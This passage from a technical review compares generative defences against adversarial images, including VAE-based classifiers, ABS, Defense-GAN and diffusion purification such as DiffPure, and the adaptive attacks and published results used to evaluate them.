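Ghosh and colleagues use a single encoder f and a single decoder g for all classes. They assign each class y a fixed centre μ_y in the latent space. On MNIST, the code has ten numbers, and each digit's centre has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The training loss for an image x of class y is

$$\lVert x - g(f(x) + \epsilon)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert f(x) - \mu_y\rVert_2^2$$

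The first term trains the decoder to reproduce the image from a slightly disturbed code, and the second pulls the code towards its class centre. The noise ε has a variance of 1/3000 per coordinate, or a standard deviation of 0.018. Any two centres are √2 apart, about 77 standard deviations, so the regions around them hardly overlap.

The classifier labels an image by finding the centre nearest to the image's code. It rejects the image if the code is too far from that centre or if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold τ.

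An attacker who wants a picture of a 3 labelled 8 needs its code to be near the centre for 8s, but the decoder will probably draw an 8 from that code. Attackers face the same conflict with the capsule detectors of Frosst and colleagues.

By the triangle inequality, an attacker who may change the image by at most γ in L2 can succeed only if the decoded 8 lies within τ + γ of the original 3. The defence therefore needs sharp reconstructions, which allow a small τ, and classes that are far apart in pixel space. When Ghosh and colleagues let the encoder learn its noise level, as in a standard VAE, the reconstructions became blurrier, so they had to raise the threshold and detected far fewer adversarial images.

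They tested the method on three datasets. COIL-100 contains pictures of 100 objects at 128 by 128 pixels.

| Dataset | Accuracy without rejection | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67% | 97.97% | 0.22% | 1.81% |
| SVHN | 95.06% | 92.80% | 4.58% | 2.62% |
| COIL-100 | 99.89% | 98.40% | 0% | 1.60% |

The last three columns are for clean images with both thresholds in place. For a rejected image, the defender can search for the code with the smallest reconstruction error, starting once from each class centre, and use the class centre nearest to that code as the label. This recovered 110 of the 181 rejected MNIST digits. On digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method, it gave the right label for 97% at ε = 0.06 and 87% at ε = 0.3.

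When the attack used only the encoder, the share of MNIST images that were both mislabelled and accepted never exceeded 3.9%. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a stronger attack, in which the attacker had access to the decoder and both thresholds. The attack's objective combined the reconstruction error, the distance to the target centre and the size of the change to the image. They ran it on 1,000 images each from MNIST and SVHN, targeting all nine wrong classes, and none of the resulting images was both mislabelled and accepted.

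That is better evidence than *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) suggests, since the paper mentions only the fast gradient sign method. But the evidence comes from a single attack, which the defenders designed and which optimises several competing terms at once, as the unsuccessful attacks on deep Bayes did. A feature-matching attack, which would aim for the code of a real 8, would still have to pass the reconstruction test here, so the result for deep Bayes does not necessarily apply. Ghosh and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to ImageNet, because VAEs do not generate such images well enough.

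### Why photographs are harder

Schott and colleagues had the same difficulty with ABS. In *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (2018), a version of the ABS paper under another title, they report that ABS classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary experiment. They add that using one VAE per class scales poorly to more classes and to more complex images.

Much of the problem comes from pixels that have nothing to do with the class. Suppose that 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat distinguish it from a dog, and the other 2,972 represent grass, sky and lighting. The VAE for cats reproduces the 100 values with an error of 0.1 each, and the VAE for dogs with an error of 0.3 each. But the VAE for dogs happened to be trained on more images of grass, and its error on the background is 0.10 per value, compared with 0.12 for the VAE for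 cats.

| Squared error | VAE for cats | VAE for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 decisive values | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 2,972 background values | 42.8 | 29.7 |
| Total | 43.8 | 38.7 |

The classifier picks "dog", although the VAE for cats is three times as accurate on the part of the image that matters. If the background were plain black, as in MNIST, and both VAEs reproduced it ten times as accurately, the background errors would shrink to 0.4 and 0.3. The totals would then be 1.4 and 9.3, and the classifier would pick "cat".

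Fetaya and colleagues explain why ordinary training does little to correct this. A model of images and labels together minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x, y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

If a model ignores the class and gives each of C labels the same probability, the second term is only log C, or 3.3 bits with ten classes. They also trained a PixelCNN++, a later version of the network used in PixelDefend, on CIFAR-10. It used 3.05 bits per value to encode a photograph, or about 9,370 bits in total. Learning the labels perfectly would reduce that total by at most 0.04%, which is less than a tiny improvement in modelling grass would reduce it.

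That network classified 25% of the photographs correctly. When Fetaya and colleagues gave classification errors a weight of 1,000 in the training loss, its accuracy rose to 86%, but it then needed 3.34 bits per value, so it had become a worse model of images.

ABS cannot ignore the label in quite this way, because each VAE is trained on only one class. But reproducing backgrounds still improves each VAE's training objective far more than reproducing the details that distinguish its class from others, and ABS has no other training to correct this.

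### Blending one photograph into another

Low accuracy is only part of the difficulty with natural images. Fetaya and colleagues mostly used a normalizing flow, which computes exact likelihoods. Without extra training on labels, it reached 97% accuracy on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10, close to the 54% of ABS. Dividing the image term of the loss by the number of pixel values gave the label much more weight and raised accuracy to 99% on MNIST and 83% on CIFAR-10.

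Even this better classifier could not use likelihood to detect a wrong label. The right class gets a probability of 99.999% if its log-likelihood (in natural logarithms) is only about 14 higher than that of each other class. The log-likelihoods of images run into the thousands and vary by much more than 14 from one photograph to the next, so a picture of a cat labelled "dog" has a log-likelihood well within the normal range for dogs. But Deep Bayes's logit detector relies on such pairs being unusually unlikely.

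Fetaya and colleagues next attacked the classifier and a likelihood threshold together. They used a Carlini-Wagner attack with an extra term for the threshold, and the boundary attack from the ABS tests. In the boundary attack, they treated "not a real image" as an eleventh class, started from a real photograph of the target class, and moved towards the original image. The table shows how often each attack both fooled the classifier and went undetected.

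| Dataset | L2 limit | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 17% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 6% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack always succeeded, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of clean test images. The model would have seemed robust if tested only with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues did not try the boundary attack.

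To find out why the two datasets differ so much, they blended pairs of images from different classes, a little at a time:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1 - \alpha)x_0$$

For MNIST digits, the likelihood of the blended images fell steeply between the two originals, and all the blends passed the threshold in only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs. For CIFAR-10 photographs, all the blends passed in every one of the 1,179 pairs, and on average they were slightly more likely than the real photographs. The boundary attack moves between two such originals, so it has to cross a region of rejected images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

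CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues tested one difference by replacing the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified the digits with 98% accuracy, but the number of bits needed to encode an image rose from 1.10 to 4.58 per value. Blends of two such images no longer had low likelihoods, unlike blends of the original digits but like blends of photographs. Changing the background was therefore enough to cause the failure, even though the pixels that decide the class stayed the same.

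### A nearly perfect model can still be fooled

One might hope that a better generative model would solve the problem. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case where it does not. Take points in 100 dimensions, with two equally common classes:

- Class 0 has 1% of its points inside a ball of radius 1 and 99% in a thin shell around it, between radius 1 and 1.1.
- Class 1 has 0.1% of its points inside the same ball and the rest far away, between radius 2 and 3.

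A point inside the ball belongs to class 0 with 91% probability. Suppose a model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over everything within radius 1.1. In 100 dimensions, the inner ball fills only 1/1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1/13,781 of that volume. The model therefore puts far too little of class 0's probability inside the ball, and assigns a point there to class 1 with 93% probability.

The model describes the data very well, with a KL divergence of about 0.04 from the true distribution of class 0. But almost half of all points lie in the shell, and an attacker can move any of them into the ball by changing it by at most 0.1. The correct class is still 0, but the model confidently classifies the moved point as 1. The change also increases the likelihood, so a likelihood threshold does not detect the attack.

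The example is artificial, and photographs may not be arranged this way. But it shows that fitting the data well doesn't guarantee that a generative classifier is robust or can detect attacks.

### Putting class information back

The usual remedy is to train the generative model to separate the classes as well as describe them. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, say that underuse of class information may be one reason a much newer type of generative model also has low accuracy. They note that adding a discriminative term improves accuracy but makes the model worse at generating images.

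Ju and Wagner applied this remedy to ABS in 2020. To handle harder datasets, their model, E-ABS, adds discriminative training, which lets each class's model learn from images of other classes. Without it, a powerful decoder trained on cats may also reproduce dogs accurately, so its reconstruction error no longer indicates the class. A Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, calls these out-of-domain reconstructions. It reports that correcting them, along with other changes, extended robust generative classifiers from simple digits to structured colour images. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found that how similarity between an image and its reconstruction is measured was also critical, consistent with Li and colleagues' suspicion about squared pixel error.

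Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) returned to the deep Bayes approach in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*. Their VAE models both the photograph and its VGG features, and has a separate latent variable for adversarial changes. They train the VAE only on clean images, with this variable set to zero, and the encoder estimates the variable at test time. On CIFAR-10, they report over 80% accuracy under projected gradient descent at ε = 0.05 and about 50% at ε = 0.1.

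These figures are weak evidence of robustness. Zhao and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method and 30 steps of projected gradient descent. They report using the L2 norm for projected gradient descent. If ε is also an L2 distance, a change of 0.1 spread evenly over a photograph alters each value by 0.0018, less than half of one brightness level. GBZ also appeared somewhat robust in these tests, four years after an adaptive attack had reduced its accuracy to 1%, so the tests can miss a broken defence. No VAE classifier from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested against an attack designed specifically for it.

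Other researchers built generative classifiers without VAEs. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, used adversarial training to learn an unnormalised density for each class, which is a score that ranks images by likelihood but need not sum to one over all images. The classifier performed about as well as an adversarially trained ordinary classifier of similar size on clean images and small perturbations, and much better when the perturbations were larger than those used in training. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025) also learns such a score, by training a network to tell real images from ones made with projected gradient descent, and adds ordinary adversarial training for the classifier. Its experiments include CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both methods require the defender to generate adversarial images during training, and avoiding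 this was one of the original attractions of generative defences.

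## Defense-GAN and analysis by synthesis compared

Jalal and colleagues cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%, while ABS kept 80% in Schott and colleagues' L2 tests. These figures come from different attacks with different limits, so they are not good evidence that ABS is much stronger. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, ran the same new attack on both defences and needed larger image changes to fool Defense-GAN than to fool ABS.

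### The inversion attack

The attack looks for an image x′ that is close to the original x but gets a wrong label. It minimises

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \max\big(h_y(x') - h_c(x'),\, 0\big)$$

where h_y is the defended model's score for the true class y, and h_c is its score for a wrong class c. The second term disappears once the wrong class is ahead. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, a search over the constant λ finds the smallest change that works.

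The hard part is the gradient. In both defences, a class's score depends on x′ partly through z\*, the code that the search returns:

$$\nabla_{x'} h = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x'} + \left(\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial h}{\partial z^*}$$

The attacker therefore needs ∂z\*/∂x′, which describes how the best code changes when the image changes. Computing it by unrolling the whole search tends to make the gradient explode or vanish. An exact formula requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives at every update, which is slow for long codes.

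Chen and colleagues use the fact that a search needs few steps if it starts close to its goal. They create such a start artificially:

1. Run the full search on the current image x′ to find z\*.
2. Take five gradient steps uphill from z\*, so that the reconstruction error rises.
3. Treat the code reached as a new starting point, and take gradient steps back down to z\*.
4. Differentiate through this short replay only, ignoring the original search.
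5. Use the resulting gradient to update x′, then start again from step 1.

The replay can stand in for the full search because its derivative approaches the exact one quickly. Let η be the step size, J the matrix of derivatives of the generated pixels with respect to the code, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error. If J and H barely change during the replay, T steps give

$$\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial x'} \approx 2\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (I - \eta H)^t J^\top$$

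As the number of steps grows, this sum approaches the exact derivative, 2H⁻¹Jᵀ. Five steps recover 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of the exact value in a direction where ηH is 0.5, but only 41% where ηH is 0.1.

Larger steps therefore give a better gradient, as long as the replay still returns to z\*. Chen and colleagues choose the step size for each image in a trial run. For each candidate, they divide the rise in error on the way up by the error that remains after coming back down, and they keep the step size with the highest ratio. Their proof that the approximation works assumes that the search has found the best code, but Defense-GAN's search often fails to find it.

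They run the attack from two starting images, the original and an adversarial image inside the generator's range, and keep the better result. They find the adversarial image in much the same way as Athalye and colleagues did. They also train an encoder on generated images and start each search from the code it predicts. They don't use this code as z\* itself, because it is too inaccurate and would spoil the gradient.

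With this head start, the inversion attack needs 150 search steps on Defense-GAN for each update of the image, compared with 300 for BPDA. A black-box attack that estimates the gradient from 50 random changes to the image needs 50 searches of 300 steps per update. Over the 75 updates that Chen and colleagues allowed, the totals are 11,250 steps for the inversion attack, 22,500 for BPDA and more than a million for the black-box attack.

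The replay should hardly matter for ABS, because the term containing ∂z\*/∂x′ vanishes at the best code. Defense-GAN gets its score from a separate classifier, so the term does not vanish and the attacker has to approximate it.

### BPDA far from the generator's range

BPDA avoids calculating ∂z\*/∂x′ by treating any change in the input as an equal change in the reconstruction. Athalye and colleagues derived this shortcut for defences whose output stays close to their input. Chen and colleagues point out that it therefore relies on the adversarial image being near the generator's range.

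A generator whose range is a circle of radius 1 shows how BPDA's assumption fails for inputs off the range. If the input lies on the circle, moving it sideways by 0.01 moves the nearest point on the circle by 0.01, as BPDA assumes. If the input is 2 from the centre, the same movement moves the nearest point by only 0.005, and if it is 0.5 from the centre, by 0.02. Moving the input directly towards or away from the centre doesn't move the nearest point at all.

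Shorter codes make this worse, because the generator fits images less closely and its range has fewer dimensions. When Chen and colleagues shortened Defense-GAN's code from 32 numbers to 8, the average change BPDA needed rose by 63%, while the change the inversion attack needed rose by only 3%. Testing with BPDA alone would have suggested that a weaker generator makes a much stronger defence. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA worked as well as it did for Athalye and colleagues because their generator used a long code of 128 numbers.

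Inaccurate gradients are still a problem when testing these defences. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) counts GAN and VAE projection among the early methods and describes their successors as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks that compute gradients accurately.

### The result on 3s and 5s

To keep the task simple, Chen and colleagues used only the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST. Their images were 32 by 32 pixels, with values from −1 to 1, and their plots of accuracy against distance cover 100 images. Both defences used the same type of convolutional network. The table gives the mean L2 change that each attack needed, in their units. For ABS, they used the latent descent attack of Schott and colleagues as their version of BPDA.

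| Length of code | Defense-GAN, inversion attack | Defense-GAN, BPDA | ABS, inversion attack | ABS, latent descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 | 4.85 | 6.16 |
| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 | 4.14 | 5.65 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 | 3.90 | 5.34 |

The inversion attack needed a 19% larger change against Defense-GAN than against ABS with codes of length 8, and a 43% larger change with codes of length 32. Defense-GAN was also more robust than ABS against the older attacks. Chen and colleagues found that both defences gave protection comparable to adversarial training, so it would be too strong to call either one broken on this task.

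This is the most direct comparison of the two defences, but it covers only two digit classes. With all ten, an attacker could aim for the closest of nine wrong classes, and the GAN would have to cover ten classes. Either change could affect one defence more than the other. The comparison also uses new versions of the defences, not the originals. For example, Schott and colleagues tried 8,000 random codes per class before taking 50 gradient steps, whereas the ABS searches here took up to 350. The reported means have no error margins.

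The attack may also be better suited to ABS, where its gradient should be almost exact. For Defense-GAN, the gradient relies on a short replay and on a search that may have stopped at the wrong code. A better attack might therefore reduce Defense-GAN's distances more than those of ABS. One candidate, which Chen and colleagues did not include, is the method of Jalal and colleagues, which averages over the errors of the defender's search.

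### Holes in the latent space

Chen and colleagues also examined the images Defense-GAN's generator produced when an attack succeeded. Many were ambiguous shapes that belonged to neither class. The classifier was then labeling an image that was not a digit, and a small change could switch the label from one class to the other. Chen and colleagues call the codes that produce such images "holes" in the latent space. In ABS, a hole can also be a code from which one class's decoder produces an image of another class.

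A GAN that covers several classes always has some holes, because a continuous generator also produces images between the classes. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that this happens no matter how the generator was trained, if the codes are Gaussian and the real data fall into separate pieces.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how common such images must be. Suppose the data form two equally common pieces, a distance D apart, and the generated image moves at most L times as far as the code does. To cross from one piece to the other, the code must pass through a strip at least D/L wide, where every code produces an image in the gap. If the generator covers both pieces equally, their theorem implies that at least 36% of its images fall in the gap when D/L is 1, and at least 4% when it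 is 0.1. A larger L allows a narrower strip but cannot eliminate it. Tanielian and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the number of classes, and name MNIST digits as a likely example of separate pieces.

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that the generator can produce fewer of these images by leaving out some kinds of real image. This omission, called mode dropping, harms a projection defence in another way. If the GAN never learned to draw 7s with a bar through the stem, the nearest image it can generate to such a 7 may be a different digit, even without an attack.

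These percentages describe codes drawn at random, but an attacker chooses the input and so influences which code the search finds. Even a rarely used hole is dangerous if its image lies close to a real digit.

### Two attempts to avoid the holes

Chen and colleagues added a penalty to Defense-GAN's search to steer it toward codes typical of the prior, meaning codes whose individual numbers look like a sample from a standard Gaussian. The penalty grows as the numbers depart from that distribution, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples. Even with a strong penalty, the generator could still produce images unlike the real data.

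This is perhaps unsurprising, because the penalty ignores the order of a code's coordinates. If a code produces a clean 3, shuffling its coordinates leaves the penalty unchanged, but the shuffled code could produce anything, including an image in a hole.

For ABS, they estimated how common each code was by fitting a Gaussian to the codes of the training images, and penalised codes whose density fell below a threshold. This did not significantly improve robustness. A single Gaussian can even assign its highest density to a region with no training codes. If the training codes cluster around −1 and 1, for instance, the fitted Gaussian peaks at 0.

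Bouman and Heskes (2025) found a similar problem in anomaly detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, they conclude that distances and densities in the latent space do not always reveal such inputs.

Tanielian and colleagues find the strip between classes differently, by looking for codes where the generated image changes unusually fast as the code changes. They discard those codes to improve the images a GAN generates. A defender could try discarding them during inversion too, but an attacker who knew this would look for holes where the image changes more slowly.

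### Why a stronger generator weakened ABS

A longer code gives a generator more freedom, and lengthening it from 8 numbers to 32 reduced the change needed to fool ABS by 20%. Chen and colleagues compared the reconstructions to find out why. The VAE for one digit could redraw a different digit well with long codes but not with short ones, so with long codes a good reconstruction no longer showed which class the image belonged to.

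The safety bound for ABS shows the same effect. Ignoring the code penalties, the bound is 1.5 when the nearest wrong-class image is 7 away and the true class's reconstruction is 4 away. If longer codes improve both decoders and these distances fall to 5 and 3, the bound shrinks to 1 even though every reconstruction is better.

Bouman and Heskes show that autoencoders can reconstruct images far from anything in their training data. In their simplest case, all the training points, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), lie on a diagonal line. An autoencoder with a one-number code learns the line and perfectly reproduces (100, 100), which is far from any training point. In their experiments, they also found good reconstructions between clusters of training points.

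They studied plain autoencoders, while ABS adds a penalty for unusual codes. The penalty should help with points like (100, 100), which need an extreme code, but it helps much less with points between clusters, whose codes can be ordinary.

Longer codes did little harm to Defense-GAN. Its single generator has to draw both 3s and 5s, and the classifier assigns the label, so the generator's ability to draw either digit does not by itself weaken the defense.

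Chen and colleagues recommend limiting the generator's power, for example by matching the length of the code to the number of dimensions in the data, but leave this for later work. Such a limit would be hard to apply to natural images, because a short code cannot describe the background of a photograph.

### Published distances on one scale

Papers on these defences report L2 distances in different units. Two conversions bring them to the scale with pixels from 0 to 1:

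- If the pixels run from −1 to 1, halve the distance, since every difference between two pixels is twice as large.
- If the distance is "normalised" by the number of pixels, multiply it by 784 for MNIST.

Athalye and colleagues give the figure for their undefended network with and without normalisation, as 0.0019 and 1.45, and only a factor of 784 fits both (0.0019 × 784 is 1.49, with the difference due to rounding). They describe the normalised distance as a root mean square, which would suggest a factor of 28 instead. Jalal and colleagues explicitly divide by 784.

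| Model | Attack | As published | L2 with pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Athalye and colleagues | Mean 0.0019 | 1.45 |
| Defense-GAN, if projection were perfect | Range search | Mean 0.0027 | 2.1 |
| Defense-GAN | Range search with noise | 3% accuracy at 0.0051 | 4.0 |
| Defense-GAN, only 3s and 5s | Inversion attack | Mean 5.57 to 5.76 | 2.79 to 2.88 |
| ABS, only 3s and 5s | Inversion attack | Mean 3.90 to 4.85 | 1.95 to 2.43 |
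| ABS | Best of many | Median 2.3 | 2.3 |
| ABS | Best of many | 80% accuracy at 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distances reported by Chen and colleagues may need one more correction, because MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and the images in these tests were 32. Adding a black border would not change the distances, but enlarging the images would increase them by about 14%.

Once converted to the same scale, the attack limits are too different for the 3% and 80% accuracies to be compared directly. Defense-GAN fell to 3% at a limit of 4.0, while ABS kept 80% at 1.5. A limit of 4.0 lets an attacker turn 16 pixels from black to white, compared with only two at 1.5. ABS would also do much worse at 4.0, since its median of 2.3 means that changes of that size or smaller are enough to make it fail on half its images. Some changes of size 4.0 may also come close to altering the true digit, since Tramèr and colleagues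 turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, an L2 change of at most 4.5. There seems to be no published test of Defense-GAN at 1.5 under the attack that reduced it to 3%.

The 2.1 for Defense-GAN is also not directly comparable with the 2.3 for ABS, because the 2.1 is a mean for one attack on an idealised projection and the 2.3 is a median for the best of many attacks on a working model. The two teams' undefended networks differed too, one with a mean of 1.45 and the other with a median of 1.1.

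Comparisons within a single set of tests are more reliable. Defense-GAN's accuracies of 55% and 3% were measured with the same limit and search settings, so they show that the later attack was stronger. Schott and colleagues found that ABS resisted L2 attacks better than the adversarially trained network they used, but they did not test Defense-GAN. Only Chen and colleagues compared the two defences directly, and they found that Defense-GAN did better in L2 on two digits.

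For ABS with codes of length 8, the inversion attack's mean of 2.43 is close to the original median of 2.3, so the comparison doesn't suggest that the original tests badly overestimated its robustness. But an attacker would probably need smaller changes with nine wrong classes to choose from than with only one, so the inversion attack might get below 2.3 if it were run on all ten digits.

### The defence and the generator are separate choices

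Defense-GAN uses a GAN for projection, and ABS uses VAEs as a generative classifier. If one performs better, the reason could be the type of generator or the way the defence uses it. Testing projection with a VAE and generative classification with a GAN for each class, on the same images and with the same attack, would separate these two effects, but Chen and colleagues tested only the original pairings.

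Either type of generator can do the projection. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, used both StyleGAN2, a GAN, and NVAE, a VAE. These models describe an image with many codes, ranging from its overall layout to its fine details. The defence mostly keeps the input's layout codes and replaces the detail codes with new random ones, on the theory that small adversarial changes affect mainly the details. In tests on faces and cars, it was competitive with autoencoders trained specifically for defence. The tests used the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, with gradients averaged over the defence's random choices.

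The type of generator still matters. A GAN's discriminator can detect blurry images, so the generator learns to produce sharp ones, but it can leave out rare kinds of image with little penalty. A VAE's training objective heavily penalizes a bad reconstruction of any training image, which pushes the model to cover them all. Where details are uncertain, it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

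In a projection defence, the classifier receives the blurred reconstruction and may mislabel it because of the blur. Blur affects a generative classifier less, because all its decoders blur and it compares only their errors. Both defences have trouble with images that the generative model cannot produce. A projection defence can turn a clean image of this kind into one of another class, and in a generative classifier the true class appears to fit the image poorly.

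### Side by side

The amounts of computation below are for one MNIST image at the usual settings of Samangouei and colleagues and of Schott and colleagues. Generating a random image takes less computation than a gradient step because it needs no backward pass.

| | Defense-GAN | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| What it models | All classes together, with one GAN trained without labels | Each class separately, with one VAE per class |
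| What decides the class | An ordinary classifier, which receives only the nearest generated image | The lowest total of pixel error and code penalty |
| Guarantee | None | A mean L2 radius of 0.690, if every search finds the best code |
| Computing cost | 2,000 gradient steps | 80,000 random images, which the defender can store and reuse, and 500 gradient steps |
| Effect of more classes on cost | None directly, though the GAN may need a longer search | Grows in proportion to the number of classes |
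| Generator's strengths and weaknesses | Sharp images, but some kinds may be missing and some fall between classes | Better coverage of the training images, but blurred |
| Effect of a longer code (8 to 32 numbers) | Change needed to fool it falls by 3% | Change needed to fool it falls by 20% |
| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 44% | 54% |
| Known failure | Adversarial images inside the generator's range; 3% accuracy on MNIST at an L2 limit of 4.0 | Flexible decoders also redraw other classes; 8% accuracy on MNIST at an L-infinity limit of 0.3 |

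## Diffusion and autoregressive models in the same two roles

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in projection defences and VAEs in generative classifiers. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based projection defence, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than adversarial training achieved in the same comparison, but stronger attacks have since lowered that figure to about 43%. Diffusion and autoregressive models can also classify images one class at a time, as ABS does, but they need thousands of times as much computation as an ordinary classifier.

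### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, each image x is mixed with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As t runs from 1 to, typically, 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x_t goes from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise ε, and training minimises the squared error. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step it removes a little of the predicted noise and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. A diffusion model therefore has no short latent code for a defender to search for.

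### Purifying an image with noise

DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier:

1. Add noise to the input, as in the formula above, but stop early, at a step t\*. On CIFAR-10, t\* was usually equivalent to step 100 of 1,000.
2. Run the denoising steps from t\* back to 0.
3. Give the resulting image to the classifier.

With a common noise schedule, 100 steps multiply the image by 0.95 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An attack limited to 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale can change each value by up to 0.06 on the −1-to-1 scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the maximum perturbation.

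Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean images, as measured by KL divergence. They also proved that the distance between the purified image and the clean one has an upper limit that grows with t\*. The noise has to be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the object in the picture.

The first result doesn't establish how close the two distributions are when the noising stops at t\*. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the noisy attacked image and the noisy clean one are still about ten standard deviations apart along the direction of the perturbation. Much of the attack therefore survives the noise, and the denoising steps have to remove it.

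### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, a mid-sized classifier with DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the accuracies were 40.9% and 37.9%.

DiffPure also seemed to provide the long-promised defence that makes no assumptions about the attack. On CIFAR-10, a network adversarially trained against L-infinity changes kept 49% accuracy under those attacks, 19% under L2 attacks and 5% under an attack that shifts pixels sideways. DiffPure kept 70%, 71% and 55% respectively. But the best amount of noise depended on the attack, ranging from 75 steps for L-infinity to 150 for shifted pixels. The best number of search steps for Defense-GAN had similarly varied with the attack.

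They also compared generators directly by testing whether a classifier could still tell if a celebrity was wearing glasses. The attack was BPDA, averaged over the defence's random choices, with perturbations limited to 16/255.

| Generator | How the defence finds the image | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Encoder | 99.4% | 0% |
| GAN | Gradient search | 97.8% | 10.8% |
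| GAN | Encoder, then search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN | Encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Diffusion model | Noising and denoising | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The defences with the highest clean accuracy did worst under attack. This fits the earlier finding that a generator that copies its input closely also copies the perturbation. The 90.6% figure is probably too high, because BPDA later proved to be a weak attack on diffusion purifiers.

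When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger. This result deserved more suspicion than it received, because randomness could also have weakened the attack by giving the attacker unreliable gradients.

### Gradients through the denoising steps

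Denoising, like Defense-GAN's search, is a long chain of computations, and ordinary backpropagation must store every intermediate result. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

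Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with backpropagation through a shortened version of the defence, in which the diffusion model removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker then uses the gradient from this version against the full defence. Even so, 20 denoising steps filled 40 gigabytes of memory.

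Under projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when the attacker used the adjoint method and 46.8% when the attacker used the shortened process. Its accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, and 81.5% under BPDA. A defence that looks strong under AutoAttack or BPDA may therefore be much weaker than it appears.

Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoising towards the original input to preserve its content. The table shows how two kinds of steering affected GDMP.

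| Steering towards the input | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| By squared pixel error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| By structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Steering improved clean accuracy but removed most of the robustness, and evaluation with BPDA did not show this loss. Samangouei and colleagues had found the same trade-off when their search ran too long.

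An attacker can also compute the exact gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* does this by saving only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. It then works backward through the steps, recomputing and differentiating one at a time and passing the gradient to the step before. This takes extra computation, but the memory needed for differentiation no longer grows with the number of steps.

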